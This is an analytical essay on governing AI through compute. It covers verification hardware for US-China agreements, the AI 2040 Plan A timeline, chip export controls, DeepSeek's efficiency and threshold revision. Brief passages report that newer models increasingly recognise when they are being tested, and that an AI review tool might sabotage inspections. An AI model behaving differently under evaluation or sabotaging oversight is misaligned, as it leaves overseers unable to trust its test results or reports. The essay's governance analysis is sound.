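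Harack and colleagues are more specific about timing, concluding that states could verify rules on AI work in data centres "within a few years" if they made a serious effort. Under one workable scheme, states would have to build and install special-purpose verification hardware and create the shared data centre for private computations. A chart in the report marks such verification as "no" today and "yes" after five years of serious effort, so "a few" may mean five. A five-year effort that began this month would finish in late 2031.

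Harack and colleagues' conclusion is fairly robust to technical change, because they deliberately assume that developers can train large models across many sites with little loss and that algorithms will improve quickly. Under those assumptions, inspectors would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones. Even after five years, they expect only limited verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons, which move around and contain military secrets.

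The two studies agree that verification is achievable, but they aren't fully independent because Miles Brundage co-wrote them. Neither team had a complete working system to test. They found plausible answers to the problems they identified, which is weaker evidence than a system surviving an attack would be.

### What engineers have built so far

In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo Design describes a pilot it is building that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of H200s. The pilot uses DiFR, a method for checking a model's output despite small numerical differences between machines. A rack holds perhaps a few dozen chips, which is enough to show whether the parts work together but not how they would handle the traffic of a large data centre.

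Lucid Computing, a start-up, is running a test site where people try to defeat these mechanisms. It has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan and publishes the results, including the failures. This is better than letting designers evaluate their own work, but two governments preparing to rely on the equipment would want their own attackers to test it too.

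The field is very small. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya describes a Chinese community working on treaty verification as "essentially nonexistent". About 40 people attended a two-day workshop in Berkeley initiated by the Future of Life Institute. Cankaya reports that they mostly agreed on a minimum design of declared workloads, external devices and a verification cluster that can send out very little data. They also agreed that a shortage of skilled people and money was holding the work back, but not on how much a finished system would change political leaders' minds.

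The field gained much more prominent supporters on July 28, 2026, when more than 1,290 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to help build tools for a verifiable slowdown. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever among the signatories.

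Fortune (2026) explains why the letter's signatories went to the government. A company that slows down alone risks losing ground to less careful rivals, so it wants a neutral authority to confirm that the others are slowing down too. The letter asks for the means to slow down, which is easier to sign than a commitment to slow down. Still, the companies that own the data centres would have to let engineers attach the devices, so their support removes one likely source of resistance in the United States.

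### Plan A and its ten years

The most detailed schedule for using this technology is in *AI 2040: Plan A*, published on July 9, 2026, by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit known for its forecasting scenario *AI 2027*. The plan describes how the United States and China could delay superintelligence (AI that far surpasses human experts) from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction.

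*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarises the schedule. In 2029, the two countries agree to declare their large holdings of AI chips and admit each other's inspectors. They pause all new training runs but keep running existing models, while engineers fit devices to the data centres to verify that no training is taking place. Research restarts in 2030 under shared rules, which are deliberately crude in the first year so that they are easier to check. To stop training, an inspector could start by unplugging the fast network that links the racks, which anyone can check by looking for the cables.

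Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of Plan A's text, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready. This is less than half of Harack and colleagues' five years, but the initial task is also much narrower, because a device only has to confirm that no training is happening, not whether a permitted training run used the right data. Engineers can also build much of the system from existing parts. Some work on these inference-only devices is in progress and more is needed, according to a list of further work published with *Plan A*.

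The difference between the estimates is critical given the plan's timetable. A two-year effort starting now would finish in December 2028, just before the fictional agreement. A five-year effort would finish in December 2031, but in the scenario, AI takes over AI research in 2030 if nobody intervenes.

After that, the plan has roughly a decade to work with, mainly because secret projects could succeed and agreements break down. By the plan's estimates, inspectors would find about 98.5 percent of existing chips, and a state training dangerous AI on the other 1.5 percent would need "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive advantage. On agreements, Alexander points to the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years, and the START treaties, which lasted a few decades. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, notes that the plan gives its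 own agreement about a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years, or about 6 percent a year if the risk is spread evenly.

Alexander thinks dangerous AI could later be trained on hardware too small to track, within "a few decades". Inspecting large data centres then can't make an agreement safe, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered machines.

A rough calculation shows what the decade for secret projects depends on. Suppose a dangerous system would need all of the world's AI compute today. A project with 1.5 percent of it would have to wait for the requirement to fall 67-fold:

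*log(67) ÷ log(3) ≈ 3.8 years at a threefold fall each year*

Algorithmic progress would have to slow to about 1.5-fold a year for the wait to last ten years. This estimate ignores any new chips the project acquires, which would shorten the wait, and the time its researchers need, which would lengthen it. Plan A tries to slow algorithmic progress by steering developers towards larger training runs instead of more efficient methods, but it also makes almost all AI research public, so a secret project could read the results. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that somebody would probably discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to run on modest hardware. The plan's defenders reply that most past efficiency gains depended on scale, which experiments by Gundlach and colleagues also suggest.

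Finding 98.5 percent of chips would be impressive, since the search that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, which lacked a government's powers, traced only 78 percent to an owner. But the remaining 1.5 percent could still be a lot of hardware by 2029. The plan treats 2,800 H100-equivalents as 0.001 percent of the world's compute, so 1 percent would be 2.8 million, enough for almost 90 simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP.

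The decade may also be too short for researchers to learn how to make advanced AI safe. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, says the pause could then continue indefinitely. A longer pause would also give hidden projects more time.

### Which step sets the pace?

Much work remains between a prototype on one rack and a working agreement. Engineers have to turn it into a device that both states certify, crews have to install it, and the two governments have to negotiate access to the sites.

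| Step | When it is finished | Position in December 2026 | Published estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Taps and recomputation work together on real hardware | Pilot on one rack | Within Plan A's 1–2 years |
| Certified device | Attackers from both states have failed to defeat it | Early tests at one adversarial site | None for this step alone |
| Installation | Devices cover nearly all large sites | Not begun | Scher and Thiergart allow a year to make and fit simpler devices |
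| Negotiated access | Both states admit inspectors and agree how to handle alarms | No agreement | None |

The prototype is probably the quickest step, since it uses ordinary components and needs nobody's permission except the owner of the rack.

Installation is slower, but paying for more crews can speed it up. If 5,000 data centres each took a crew two weeks, 100 crews would need almost two years and 500 would need 20 weeks. Factories would have to make the devices fast enough to keep the crews busy, and it isn't clear that they could. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists manufacturing at scale among the open questions, along with whether the light in an optical cable will need amplifying after the tap has diverted some of it. Tapping only the cables that leave a cluster would require fewer taps than tapping every link between chips.

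Certification is likely to be the slowest technical step. Attackers can practise in secret on copies of the equipment, so the designers have to find the weaknesses first. One state can't complete certification alone, because Chinese engineers would have to examine any American design, or build their own version, before Beijing could rely on it. Cankaya found almost nobody in China working on this. Friedman notes that the AI Futures Project's own assessment lists core work on physical inspection, hidden signals and reporting as not started or not on track.

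The time needed to negotiate access varies the most. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests, but they didn't agree on how to verify it until 1990. In 1988, scientists from each country measured an explosion at the other's test site, an experiment that Amodo Design suggests as a model for AI. Talks on the treaty on intermediate-range missiles began in 1981, but the process went much faster once political conditions were favourable. The two countries signed that treaty in December 1987, and inspections began the following July.

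Privacy is one obstacle that engineers can reduce. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* disputes the sceptics' argument that a slowdown is unworkable because countries would refuse any monitoring that might leak trade secrets. Keeping the data on site and releasing only a one-word result is a reasonable way to protect commercial secrets. Military data centres would be harder to check, because a government may not want to admit what they are for.

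Friedman thinks the main obstacle is how power would be divided. Plan A would give Chinese companies access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which Washington would find hard to accept. A deal that preserved the American lead would look to Beijing like containment, and better taps can't settle that disagreement. The US government also doesn't own the data centres, and a formal treaty would need the Senate's consent. Friedman still supports verification research, but would start with narrow obligations and limited inspections. Harack and colleagues put more weight on technology. They say new ways of verifying missiles widened the options for arms control near the end of the Cold War. Both views fit the history, since the missile treaty needed both a workable way to verify it and two leaders who wanted a deal.

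Because engineers can work while diplomats talk, but crews can't enter a site without permission, the total time is roughly:

*total = the longer of (negotiation, certified device) + installation*

If negotiation took five years, engineers certified the device in two years during that time, and installation then took one year, the system would be working after six years. Finishing the device a year earlier would not shorten that. If a crisis brought agreement within six months, certification would take longer than negotiation, and the system would be working after three years, or after a year and a half if engineers had already certified the device.

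## Does cheaper AI defeat controls on chips?

Even a control that arrives on time achieves little if developers no longer need many chips. Critics of chip controls think AI is moving toward that point, and supporters accept the trend. Sastry and colleagues, who argued for governing AI through compute, expect better hardware and software to weaken many of the mechanisms for doing so over time. The two sides disagree about how much the controls can achieve before then.

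### Is compute a good measure of risk?

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) calls legal thresholds on training compute "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Its main evidence is that small models keep overtaking larger ones. On one public leaderboard, the best scores of models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 percent in two years. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 easily beats the older, 180-billion-parameter Falcon.

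Parameters aren't the same as compute, though. Meta trained its small model on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion:

*Llama-3 8B: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 7 × 10²³ FLOP*

*Falcon 180B: 6 × (180 × 10⁹) × (3.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP*

Llama has 1/22 of Falcon's parameters, but training it took about a fifth of the compute. That is still a big saving for two models released seven months apart, so the example supports Hooker, though less strongly than the parameter counts suggest.

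Hooker also objects that a FLOP count is the same whether or not a developer has given a model safety training. The 2023 US reporting order set a separate threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological data. One model used six times that much compute without seeming any riskier than its predecessors. A developer could also avoid the threshold by keeping less than half of the training data biological.

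The usual reply is that thresholds only have to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was a leading model, concedes that small models sometimes beat larger ones but argues that the best language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. Heim and Koessler (2024) call thresholds one tool among many, to be used alongside tests of what a model can do. Hooker's own proposal is similar, since she would combine compute with other measures and let the threshold move as the field changes. A fixed threshold would become a poor filter anyway as more models crossed it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10²⁶.

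Hooker's argument is strong against using one number to sort models, but weaker against limiting chips. An export limit makes large training runs harder whether or not anyone knows at what size a model becomes dangerous. Extra computation at run time is also a bigger problem for training thresholds than for chip limits. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model trained below a threshold could use this computation to match models trained above it, although the gains level off without further research. But the extra computation needs chips too, so a developer who gets around a training threshold this way becomes more dependent on hardware.

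### Is AI just ordinary computing?

In *Rethinking AI Governance*, Mueller (2024) of the Georgia Institute of Technology argues that "AI" is a loose name for many applications that run on a worldwide system of devices, networks, data and software, rather than a distinct thing to govern. A later version of the argument, *It's just distributed computing*, examines five proposals for governing AI and concludes that they would require "total control of distributed computing". Mueller would regulate particular applications instead, and warns that broader control could concentrate power in ways that backfire on its supporters.

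This overstates how much a government would have to control today. Sastry and colleagues propose limiting compute controls to specialised AI chips, so phones, laptops and office servers could stay outside the scheme.

The distinction may not last, however. A high-end gaming card is roughly a sixth as fast as an H100. Running for a year at 40 percent of its peak speed, it could perform about 2.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. If training requirements keep falling threefold a year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would come within reach of that one card in:

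*log(10²⁶ ÷ (2.1 × 10²¹)) ÷ log(3) ≈ 9.8 years*

The real date could be much later, because gaming cards have little memory and many efficient methods work best at large scale. But after that date, preventing anyone from having the ability would mean policing ordinary computers, which Mueller warns about.

### Are chips a permanent chokepoint?

*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a commentary from the London think tank Chatham House, gives three reasons for the claim in its title: smuggling is widespread, developers increasingly improve AI through better methods, and success depends on putting AI to use as well as on building the best model.

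An estimated 450,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025, about 2 percent of the world's leading AI chips. They could make up around a fifth of China's total if published estimates are right that the United States has 74 percent of the world's compute and seven times as much as China. That is a serious leak, but it still leaves China with far less compute than the United States.

The point about better methods is correct, but American developers can use them too. The point about adoption partly weakens Chatham House's conclusion, because serving hundreds of millions of users takes a lot of chips.

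Chatham House accepts that export controls limit the computing power of Chinese companies. It wants governments to keep compute thresholds as one layer of control, together with limits on who can query powerful models and identity checks on cloud customers. It argues against relying on chip controls alone and against assuming that the advantage they provide will last forever.

### Cheaper training helps the leaders too

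Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why better methods don't simply cancel an advantage in chips. In their model, a developer's money buys a certain amount of compute, and its algorithms turn that compute into performance:

*performance = algorithms(hardware(money))*

Both steps improve over time. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of such progress. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that every budget, including the largest, buys better performance.

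Imagine that a big developer can afford a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP and a small one can afford 10²⁵. Some new ability would take 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP today, so neither can train it yet. If the requirement falls threefold a year, the big developer gets there in one year and the small one in 5.2 years. By then, the big developer can train a model that would take about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP today. The gap between them in time is:

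*lead in years = log(ratio of their compute) ÷ log(yearly fall in the requirement)*

A hundredfold advantage in compute is therefore worth about 4.2 years. The big developer stays ahead however long this continues, but faster algorithmic progress shortens its lead in time, even if the ratio of compute stays the same. At the rates implied by Cotra's estimates, the lead would shrink to about a year and a half.

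The model assumes that both developers get the new methods at the same time and that neither changes its budget. Pilz and colleagues note that large developers have raised their spending fastest and often keep their best methods secret, which lengthens their lead. Publishing an AI model's parameters shortens that lead, because anyone can then use the AI model without training it.

A lead also matters less once performance reaches a ceiling. Software has read handwritten digits with more than 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so the leaders have almost nothing left to gain and everyone else can catch up. Some dangerous abilities may work the same way. A model that can already help someone build a working weapon is still dangerous even if a competitor has a much better model.

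### Chips for research and everyday use

If two countries have equally good models but one has seven times as many chips, it can run roughly seven times as many copies and get much more work done. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that the main American advantage is the ability to run perhaps ten times as many "AI workers" as China. RAND also expects export controls to have more effect as training clusters grow. Matching a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200s might require 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, with higher energy use and much harder engineering.

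A recent shortage in China supports the argument. In November, DeepSeek reportedly set daily limits for non-paying users and cut off long conversations to save computing power (Lim, 2026, *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*). Research also needs chips, for experiments and for running the AI systems that now do part of the work.

But scarcity can also push researchers towards cheaper methods. Language models use a mechanism called attention, which compares each piece of text with the others. In the standard design, a text ten times as long needs about 100 times as many comparisons. Brendan Burke, an analyst quoted in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026), credits Chinese companies with reducing the complexity of these calculations about tenfold by concentrating on the most relevant text. He thinks they found the method because they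 had less compute. If he is right, export limits may have helped speed up the algorithmic progress that makes them less effective.

Many users also don't need the best model. Ameya Kanitkar, whose company measures how businesses use AI, told Osmonbekov that Chinese models handle about 75 percent of engineering tasks "reasonably well" at a fifth of the cost of American ones. Chan (2026) testified to Congress that Chinese policymakers want AI to be widely useful and aren't aiming for artificial general intelligence. A country with that goal can achieve much of it with fewer chips, though it still can't match the output of a rival with seven times as many.

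None of this helps much against a small group planning an attack. Such a group might need to run only a few copies of a model for a few weeks, while a company serving the public has to handle millions of conversations a day. The argument from mass use applies to economic and military competition between countries.

### DeepSeek as a test case

DeepSeek trained its December 2024 model, V3, on H800 chips, so its engineers had to work around the slow links between them. According to the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), the engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip (about 15 percent) to manage this communication.

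V3 became famous for its training cost, which DeepSeek put at $5.6 million, or about 2.8 million chip-hours at $2 each. The figure leaves out earlier experiments, and the FBI and two other US agencies disputed it in September 2026. According to Osmonbekov, the agencies alleged that DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies had trained on the outputs of American models, and that this let DeepSeek understate its costs. China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless".

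Even if the published numbers are right, V3 is close to the historical trend. It has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

*6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP*

GPT-4 came out 21 months before DeepSeek's V3 and, by outside estimates, took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. If V3 had only matched GPT-4, the compute needed for that level of performance would have fallen about sixfold in that time, or 2.8-fold a year. V3 was better, so the true rate was somewhat higher. The Institute for Progress, which supports export controls, concludes that DeepSeek matched its American competitors' efficiency, which leaves access to large numbers of chips as the main American advantage.

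DeepSeek has also used more compute for training despite its efficiency. The main training run of DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about three times as many operations as V3's. DeepSeek and China's other top developers still rely mainly on chips from the American company Nvidia, according to Blablová and Rahman's analysis for Epoch AI, *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

The gap with American companies is real but short. Dan Wang, writing in the Hoover Institution's *America and China* last month, puts it at six to nine months. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, says six to 18 months and blames a lack of computing power, not talent, according to Li (2026), in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*. Wang also estimates that the United States has roughly seven times China's compute. If the largest training runs differed by the same ratio and nothing else mattered,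 the lead would be:

*log(7) ÷ log(3) ≈ 1.8 years, or 21 months*

Wang's estimate is less than half of that. Chinese developers may have made up the difference by learning from American models or renting chips abroad. The calculation may also overstate the expected lead, because several American companies split the country's compute and use much of it to serve customers.

Events last month suggest that both chips and access to American models matter. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which relies on anonymous sources, reports that Z.AI missed its planned November release of a model with about 3 trillion parameters, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation of their models. The new limits on renting chips could push the release into 2027. Another Chinese developer, Moonshot, expects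 the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

Z.AI also released a smaller model in November, with 750 billion parameters, and says a new design lets it match models three or four times as large. So the company was improving its efficiency while short of compute. Export limits probably slowed Chinese developers, but didn't keep them from building models close to the frontier. The slowing effect may fade as China makes more of its own chips. Experts cited in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) say the latest restrictions hurt in the short term but give Beijing more reason to develop domestic chips.

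### The same old chips can do more

Suppose every new AI chip from today has a control that works perfectly, while the 20.2 million existing chips have none. Annual sales of computing power grow 2.5-fold each year, nobody retires a chip, and each existing chip is as fast as an H100. A dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, and that requirement falls to a third of its previous level each year.

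| Years from now | Old chips' share of computing power | Old chips needed for a three-month run | Runs the old chips could do at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 32,000 | 630 |
| 1 | 40% | 10,700 | 1,900 |
| 2 | 16% | 3,600 | 5,700 |
| 3 | 6% | 1,200 | 17,000 |

After three years, the old chips are a small share of the total stock, but they can train 27 times as many models with the dangerous ability as they can today, because each training run needs only a twenty-seventh of the compute. If the largest training runs grow as fast as the total stock, the same chips can do only about a sixteenth as many of those runs as they can today.

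Old chips won't wear out fast enough to solve the problem. If a tenth of them failed each year, the rest could still do about 20 times as many runs after three years as the full stock could at the start. Two-thirds would have to disappear every year to keep the number of possible runs constant.

The result depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. The increase over three years would be about sixfold at the low end of Ho and colleagues' range and 150-fold at the high end, instead of 27-fold. It could also be smaller if the new methods work poorly on small clusters. Most old chips belong to large companies that a government can supervise, so many of the 17,000 runs are unlikely to be threats. The chips in unknown hands matter more. With the same 27-fold increase, the number of such runs that smuggled chips could support at once would rise from about 14 to nearly 380 in three years.

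### A lead, a delay or a permanent ban

Whether cheaper AI defeats chip controls depends on what a government wants from them. If it wants to keep its companies ahead, cheaper training doesn't necessarily defeat the controls, because the leading companies benefit from it too. Halving a rival's compute adds about 7.6 months to the lead if the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. It adds only about three months if that compute falls 16- to 27-fold a year, as it may have at Anthropic. Anthropic argues that the United States mainly has to avoid squandering its advantage in compute, but it competes with the companies that the controls restrict.

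Chip controls can also help a government that wants time to prepare, if it uses the delay. Pilz and colleagues expect the developers with the most compute to discover most dangerous abilities first, so governments could require them to test their models and share what they learn before others catch up. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, are withholding their methods for finding cryptographic weaknesses while they update their own systems. But some abilities have no comparable defence. Even a strong model for studying proteins may not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker one.

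Chip controls can't permanently deny everyone a fixed ability if the compute it requires keeps falling. The uncontrolled chips that already exist would eventually be enough, even if factories never made another. Some specialised models are already too small to control this way. Pilz and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only 10²⁰ FLOP, or about three days on a single H100. Starting from a published model reduces the compute needed further. Ansari notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the original training compute, which for DeepSeek-V4-Pro would be at most about 30 H100s for three months. To keep a biological weapon permanently out of reach, a government would have to control something besides chips, such as the materials and laboratory services needed to make it.

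## Can controls be made to arrive sooner or stay useful longer?

A control's years of service are its useful life minus its lead time. Governments can shorten the lead time by finishing the engineering early, installing hardware before settling its rules, or giving some of the design work to AI. They can lengthen the useful life by keeping thresholds up to date, slowing AI development, or restricting the research that makes training cheaper. A company has already tried one of these measures and probably gained only days, but some of the others could gain years.

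### Building before there is an agreement

Early engineering helps most if a crisis suddenly makes rival governments willing to agree. If the talks take six months and the engineering takes the five years that Harack and colleagues allow, a device certified beforehand would save four and a half years.

If negotiating an agreement takes longer than developing the controls, starting development early can save time only by shortening the negotiations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that strong verification could help bring about an agreement, as it has before.

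*Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends starting with pilots, then having world-class attackers test the equipment, and only then manufacturing it. The attackers could come from intelligence agencies or an international competition. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* would give the work to a US national laboratory, which could collaborate with similar projects abroad. The 1,386 employees who have so far signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) want the government to support the necessary tools.

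The first two stages are cheap by the industry's standards. Grants for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees came to $4.1 million in 2024, which is less than Anthropic spends on compute in an hour at its recent rate. Funders announced another $2 million to $10 million for hardware-enabled mechanisms in 2025.

Cheaper monitoring could also make an agreement last longer. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause AI development and watch each other for a secret restart. Chips keep accumulating during the pause, so a country that cheats needs less and less time to reach the frozen frontier. In Gan's example, the weaker country would need 12 months at the start but only 5.7 months after two years. With less warning, the countries must monitor more, and after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them. Halving the cost of monitoring moves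 that date to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

Those dates are illustrative, because Gan had to assume how much each country values the agreement. The model also has compute doubling every six months, faster than worldwide chip sales have been growing, so a real agreement might have more time.

The main objection to building early is that engineers may prepare for the wrong kind of AI. This is a good reason to hold off on manufacturing a million devices, but a weak reason to hold off on prototypes, which engineers can revise cheaply. A network tap should also stay useful longer than a chip with a fixed limit on training, because it doesn't depend on any particular threshold.

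### Hardware first, rules later

The guarantee processor described earlier keeps its rules in firmware, so manufacturers could install it before governments agree on what it should enforce. The first rule would still take about five and a half years to come into effect, because the chips would have to be designed and then come to make up 90 percent of the world's computing power. After that, if chips had to renew their permission to operate every three months, later rules, such as a new threshold, could reach all of them within three months of release.

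Updates don't work on chips whose owners can refuse them. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) therefore want inspectors to have physical access to chips until better hardware exists. They accept the 2024 CNAS report's estimate that hardware able to resist a state cheating in secret would take two to five years to develop. More than a year after that report, they knew of no significant progress toward such hardware.

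The ability to change the rules is also a security risk. Whoever steals the signing key could shut down every chip that accepts it, or remove the limits from all of them. A fixed rule is less useful but gives a thief less to exploit.

Splitting the key among several holders helps against both theft and abuse. Imagine that each of five governments has a key and an update needs three signatures. If each key has a 2 percent chance of being stolen in a given year, the chance that a thief gets at least three is:

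*10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² + 5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98 + 0.02⁵ ≈ 0.008 percent*

That assumes the thefts are independent. If all five keys use the same signature method and someone breaks it, splitting them makes no difference. This worry is more serious since this week's announcement by Anthropic and OpenAI.

Splitting the key also lets governments veto updates. Three can block an update by refusing to sign, and in a system run by the United States and China alone, either one could. If chips stop working when no update arrives, a veto can shut down everyone's data centres, but if they keep working under the old rules, it leaves an outdated threshold in force. Chips could instead keep running existing models and block the training of new ones until an update arrived, although they would need a reliable way to distinguish training a model from running one.

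Buyers already worry about remote shutdown. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in its H20 chip, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, replied publicly a few days later that its chips do not and should not have kill switches or back doors. He argued that such features would be a gift to hackers and damage trust in American technology.

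Reber's historical example was the Clipper chip, an encryption device for telephones that the US government introduced in 1993. Two agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves to listen in. In 1994, the researcher Matt Blaze found a way to use the encryption while defeating the government's access, and the project soon failed. The comparison isn't exact, because an off-switch doesn't have to reveal anyone's data. But Clipper shows that dividing a key between trusted agencies doesn't protect a system from a mistake in its design.

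One answer to buyers' fears is to install hardware that can report on a chip but can't stop it. Governments would have to respond to violations by other means, and a suspicious buyer would still want proof that the chip had no hidden off switch. Another is to give the buyer's government one of the keys and require its signature. This could work for China under a treaty, but it would defeat the purpose of an export control, because Beijing could veto any restriction on its own companies.

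Beijing may have complained partly because it wants companies to buy domestic chips. Even so, a remote off-switch would give Chinese buyers a much better reason to choose Huawei. If manufacturers want to keep the Chinese market, they will probably have to start with reporting features and leave shutdown to a later agreement.

### Keeping the threshold up to date

A legislature can make a threshold last longer by letting a regulator change it. The EU's AI Act does this for its 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, which has been becoming outdated as algorithms improve. The European Commission can amend the number through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law, without Parliament and the member states having to pass the Act again. They have three months to object and can extend that by another three.

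The Commission can also designate an individual model below the threshold, using criteria such as its test results, the quality of its training data and its number of users. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it doesn't belong in the category. Under the Act, the compute threshold is therefore already a presumption that other evidence can override.

How often the number needs changing depends on how fast the compute needed for a given ability falls. If it falls by a factor *r* each year and the regulator revises the threshold every *T* years, then just before each revision:

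*error in the threshold = r^T*

| Time between revisions | Falling 3-fold a year | Falling 16-fold a year | Falling 27-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3-fold | 16-fold | 27-fold |
| 6 months | 1.7-fold | 4-fold | 5.2-fold |
| 3 months | 1.3-fold | 2-fold | 2.3-fold |

At the historical rate of threefold a year, revising the threshold annually would be adequate, since outsiders' estimates of training compute are accurate to within a factor of three at best. At the rates Cotra's estimates imply for Anthropic, the Commission would need to revise it about every three months, and the objection period alone takes that long. A formula that lowered the threshold automatically would avoid the delay, but someone would still have to measure the rate.

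Lowering the threshold also subjects more developers to the rules. If it fell threefold each year, it would drop from 10²⁵ FLOP to 10²³ in 4.2 years. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could perform that much training in 73 days, according to Scher and colleagues' figures. Many universities and start-ups would then have to comply with rules meant for the largest companies. Tiered rules would reduce the burden by requiring a simple notification at the lower level and imposing safety duties only at the higher one.

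Adjusting a compute threshold doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, points out that frontier AI laws in several countries are largely based on the assumption that developers improve models by scaling up the main training run. Companies have since relied more on reasoning at run time, and a threshold on training compute doesn't count the compute used for that.

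Tests of ability avoid this problem because they measure the finished model. If a model can help design a pathogen, it fails the test however little compute it used. But a pass is much less informative than a failure. Scher (2026) says in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that evaluators can't currently put an upper bound on what a model can do. They may not have found the right way to draw out an ability, and newer models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

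Tests also can't happen until a model is at least partly trained, and by then a thief could already steal it. Regulators still need a way to choose which models to test, which brings them back to compute. A law that uses both compute and tests should last longer than one that uses either alone. On-chip limits gain less from tests, because a chip can count its operations but can't detect whether the resulting model is dangerous.

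### Using AI to design the controls

AI could shorten design, the longest stage of making a chip. In 2021, Google researchers reported that an AI system could arrange a chip's main blocks in under six hours, which they said took engineers months. Other researchers disputed the comparison, and arranging the blocks is only one part of design. Today's models can also write circuit descriptions, generate tests and search for faults.

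They can't speed up the factory in the same way. A wafer goes through hundreds of physical steps, and each layer has to be in place before the next one starts. Engineers also have to run real software on the first chips and test how those chips age. One standard ageing test keeps chips hot for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. AI may help by finding a fault before manufacturing begins, which would save the half-year it takes to send a corrected design through the factory again.

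Of the three years a major redesign takes, about two go to design and one to fabrication, packaging and testing. If AI speeds up only the design, the effect on a new control is:

| Speed of design | Years until the first chips ship | Years until 90% of computing power has the control |
|---|---|---|
| As now | 3 | 5.5 |
| Twice as fast | 2 | 4.5 |
| Four times as fast | 1.5 | 4 |
| Ten times as fast | 1.2 | 3.7 |
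| Instant | 1 | 3.5 |

The last column assumes that sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year and that every new chip has the control. Even if design took no time, three and a half years would remain, most of it spent waiting for new chips to outnumber old ones. But saving a year would also reduce the number of chips that never get the control. The stock of chips without it would be about six times today's when the first controlled chip shipped, instead of 16 times.

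AI can also help inspectors. Scher describes tools that would read all the code at an AI company and report only possible violations, which would protect trade secrets and save a lot of human labour. Inspectors would have to confirm that the tool had read everything and that nobody had tricked it into overlooking something. They would also have to consider whether the AI itself might sabotage the review.

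Rival states will have similar doubts about circuits designed by each other's AI. Computer-checked proofs could resolve some of these doubts, because each state can use its own software to check that a circuit meets its specification. Such a proof covers only the design, so inspectors would still have to examine the manufactured chips.

A more basic problem is that AI also speeds up the research that makes controls obsolete. Suppose a control has a lead time of 5.5 years and a useful life of seven years, which gives 1.5 years of service. If AI doubles the speed of both chip design and algorithmic progress, the lead time falls to 4.5 years but the useful life falls to 3.5. The control then arrives a year too late, and it would arrive even later if it were designed without AI.

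### Slowing AI down

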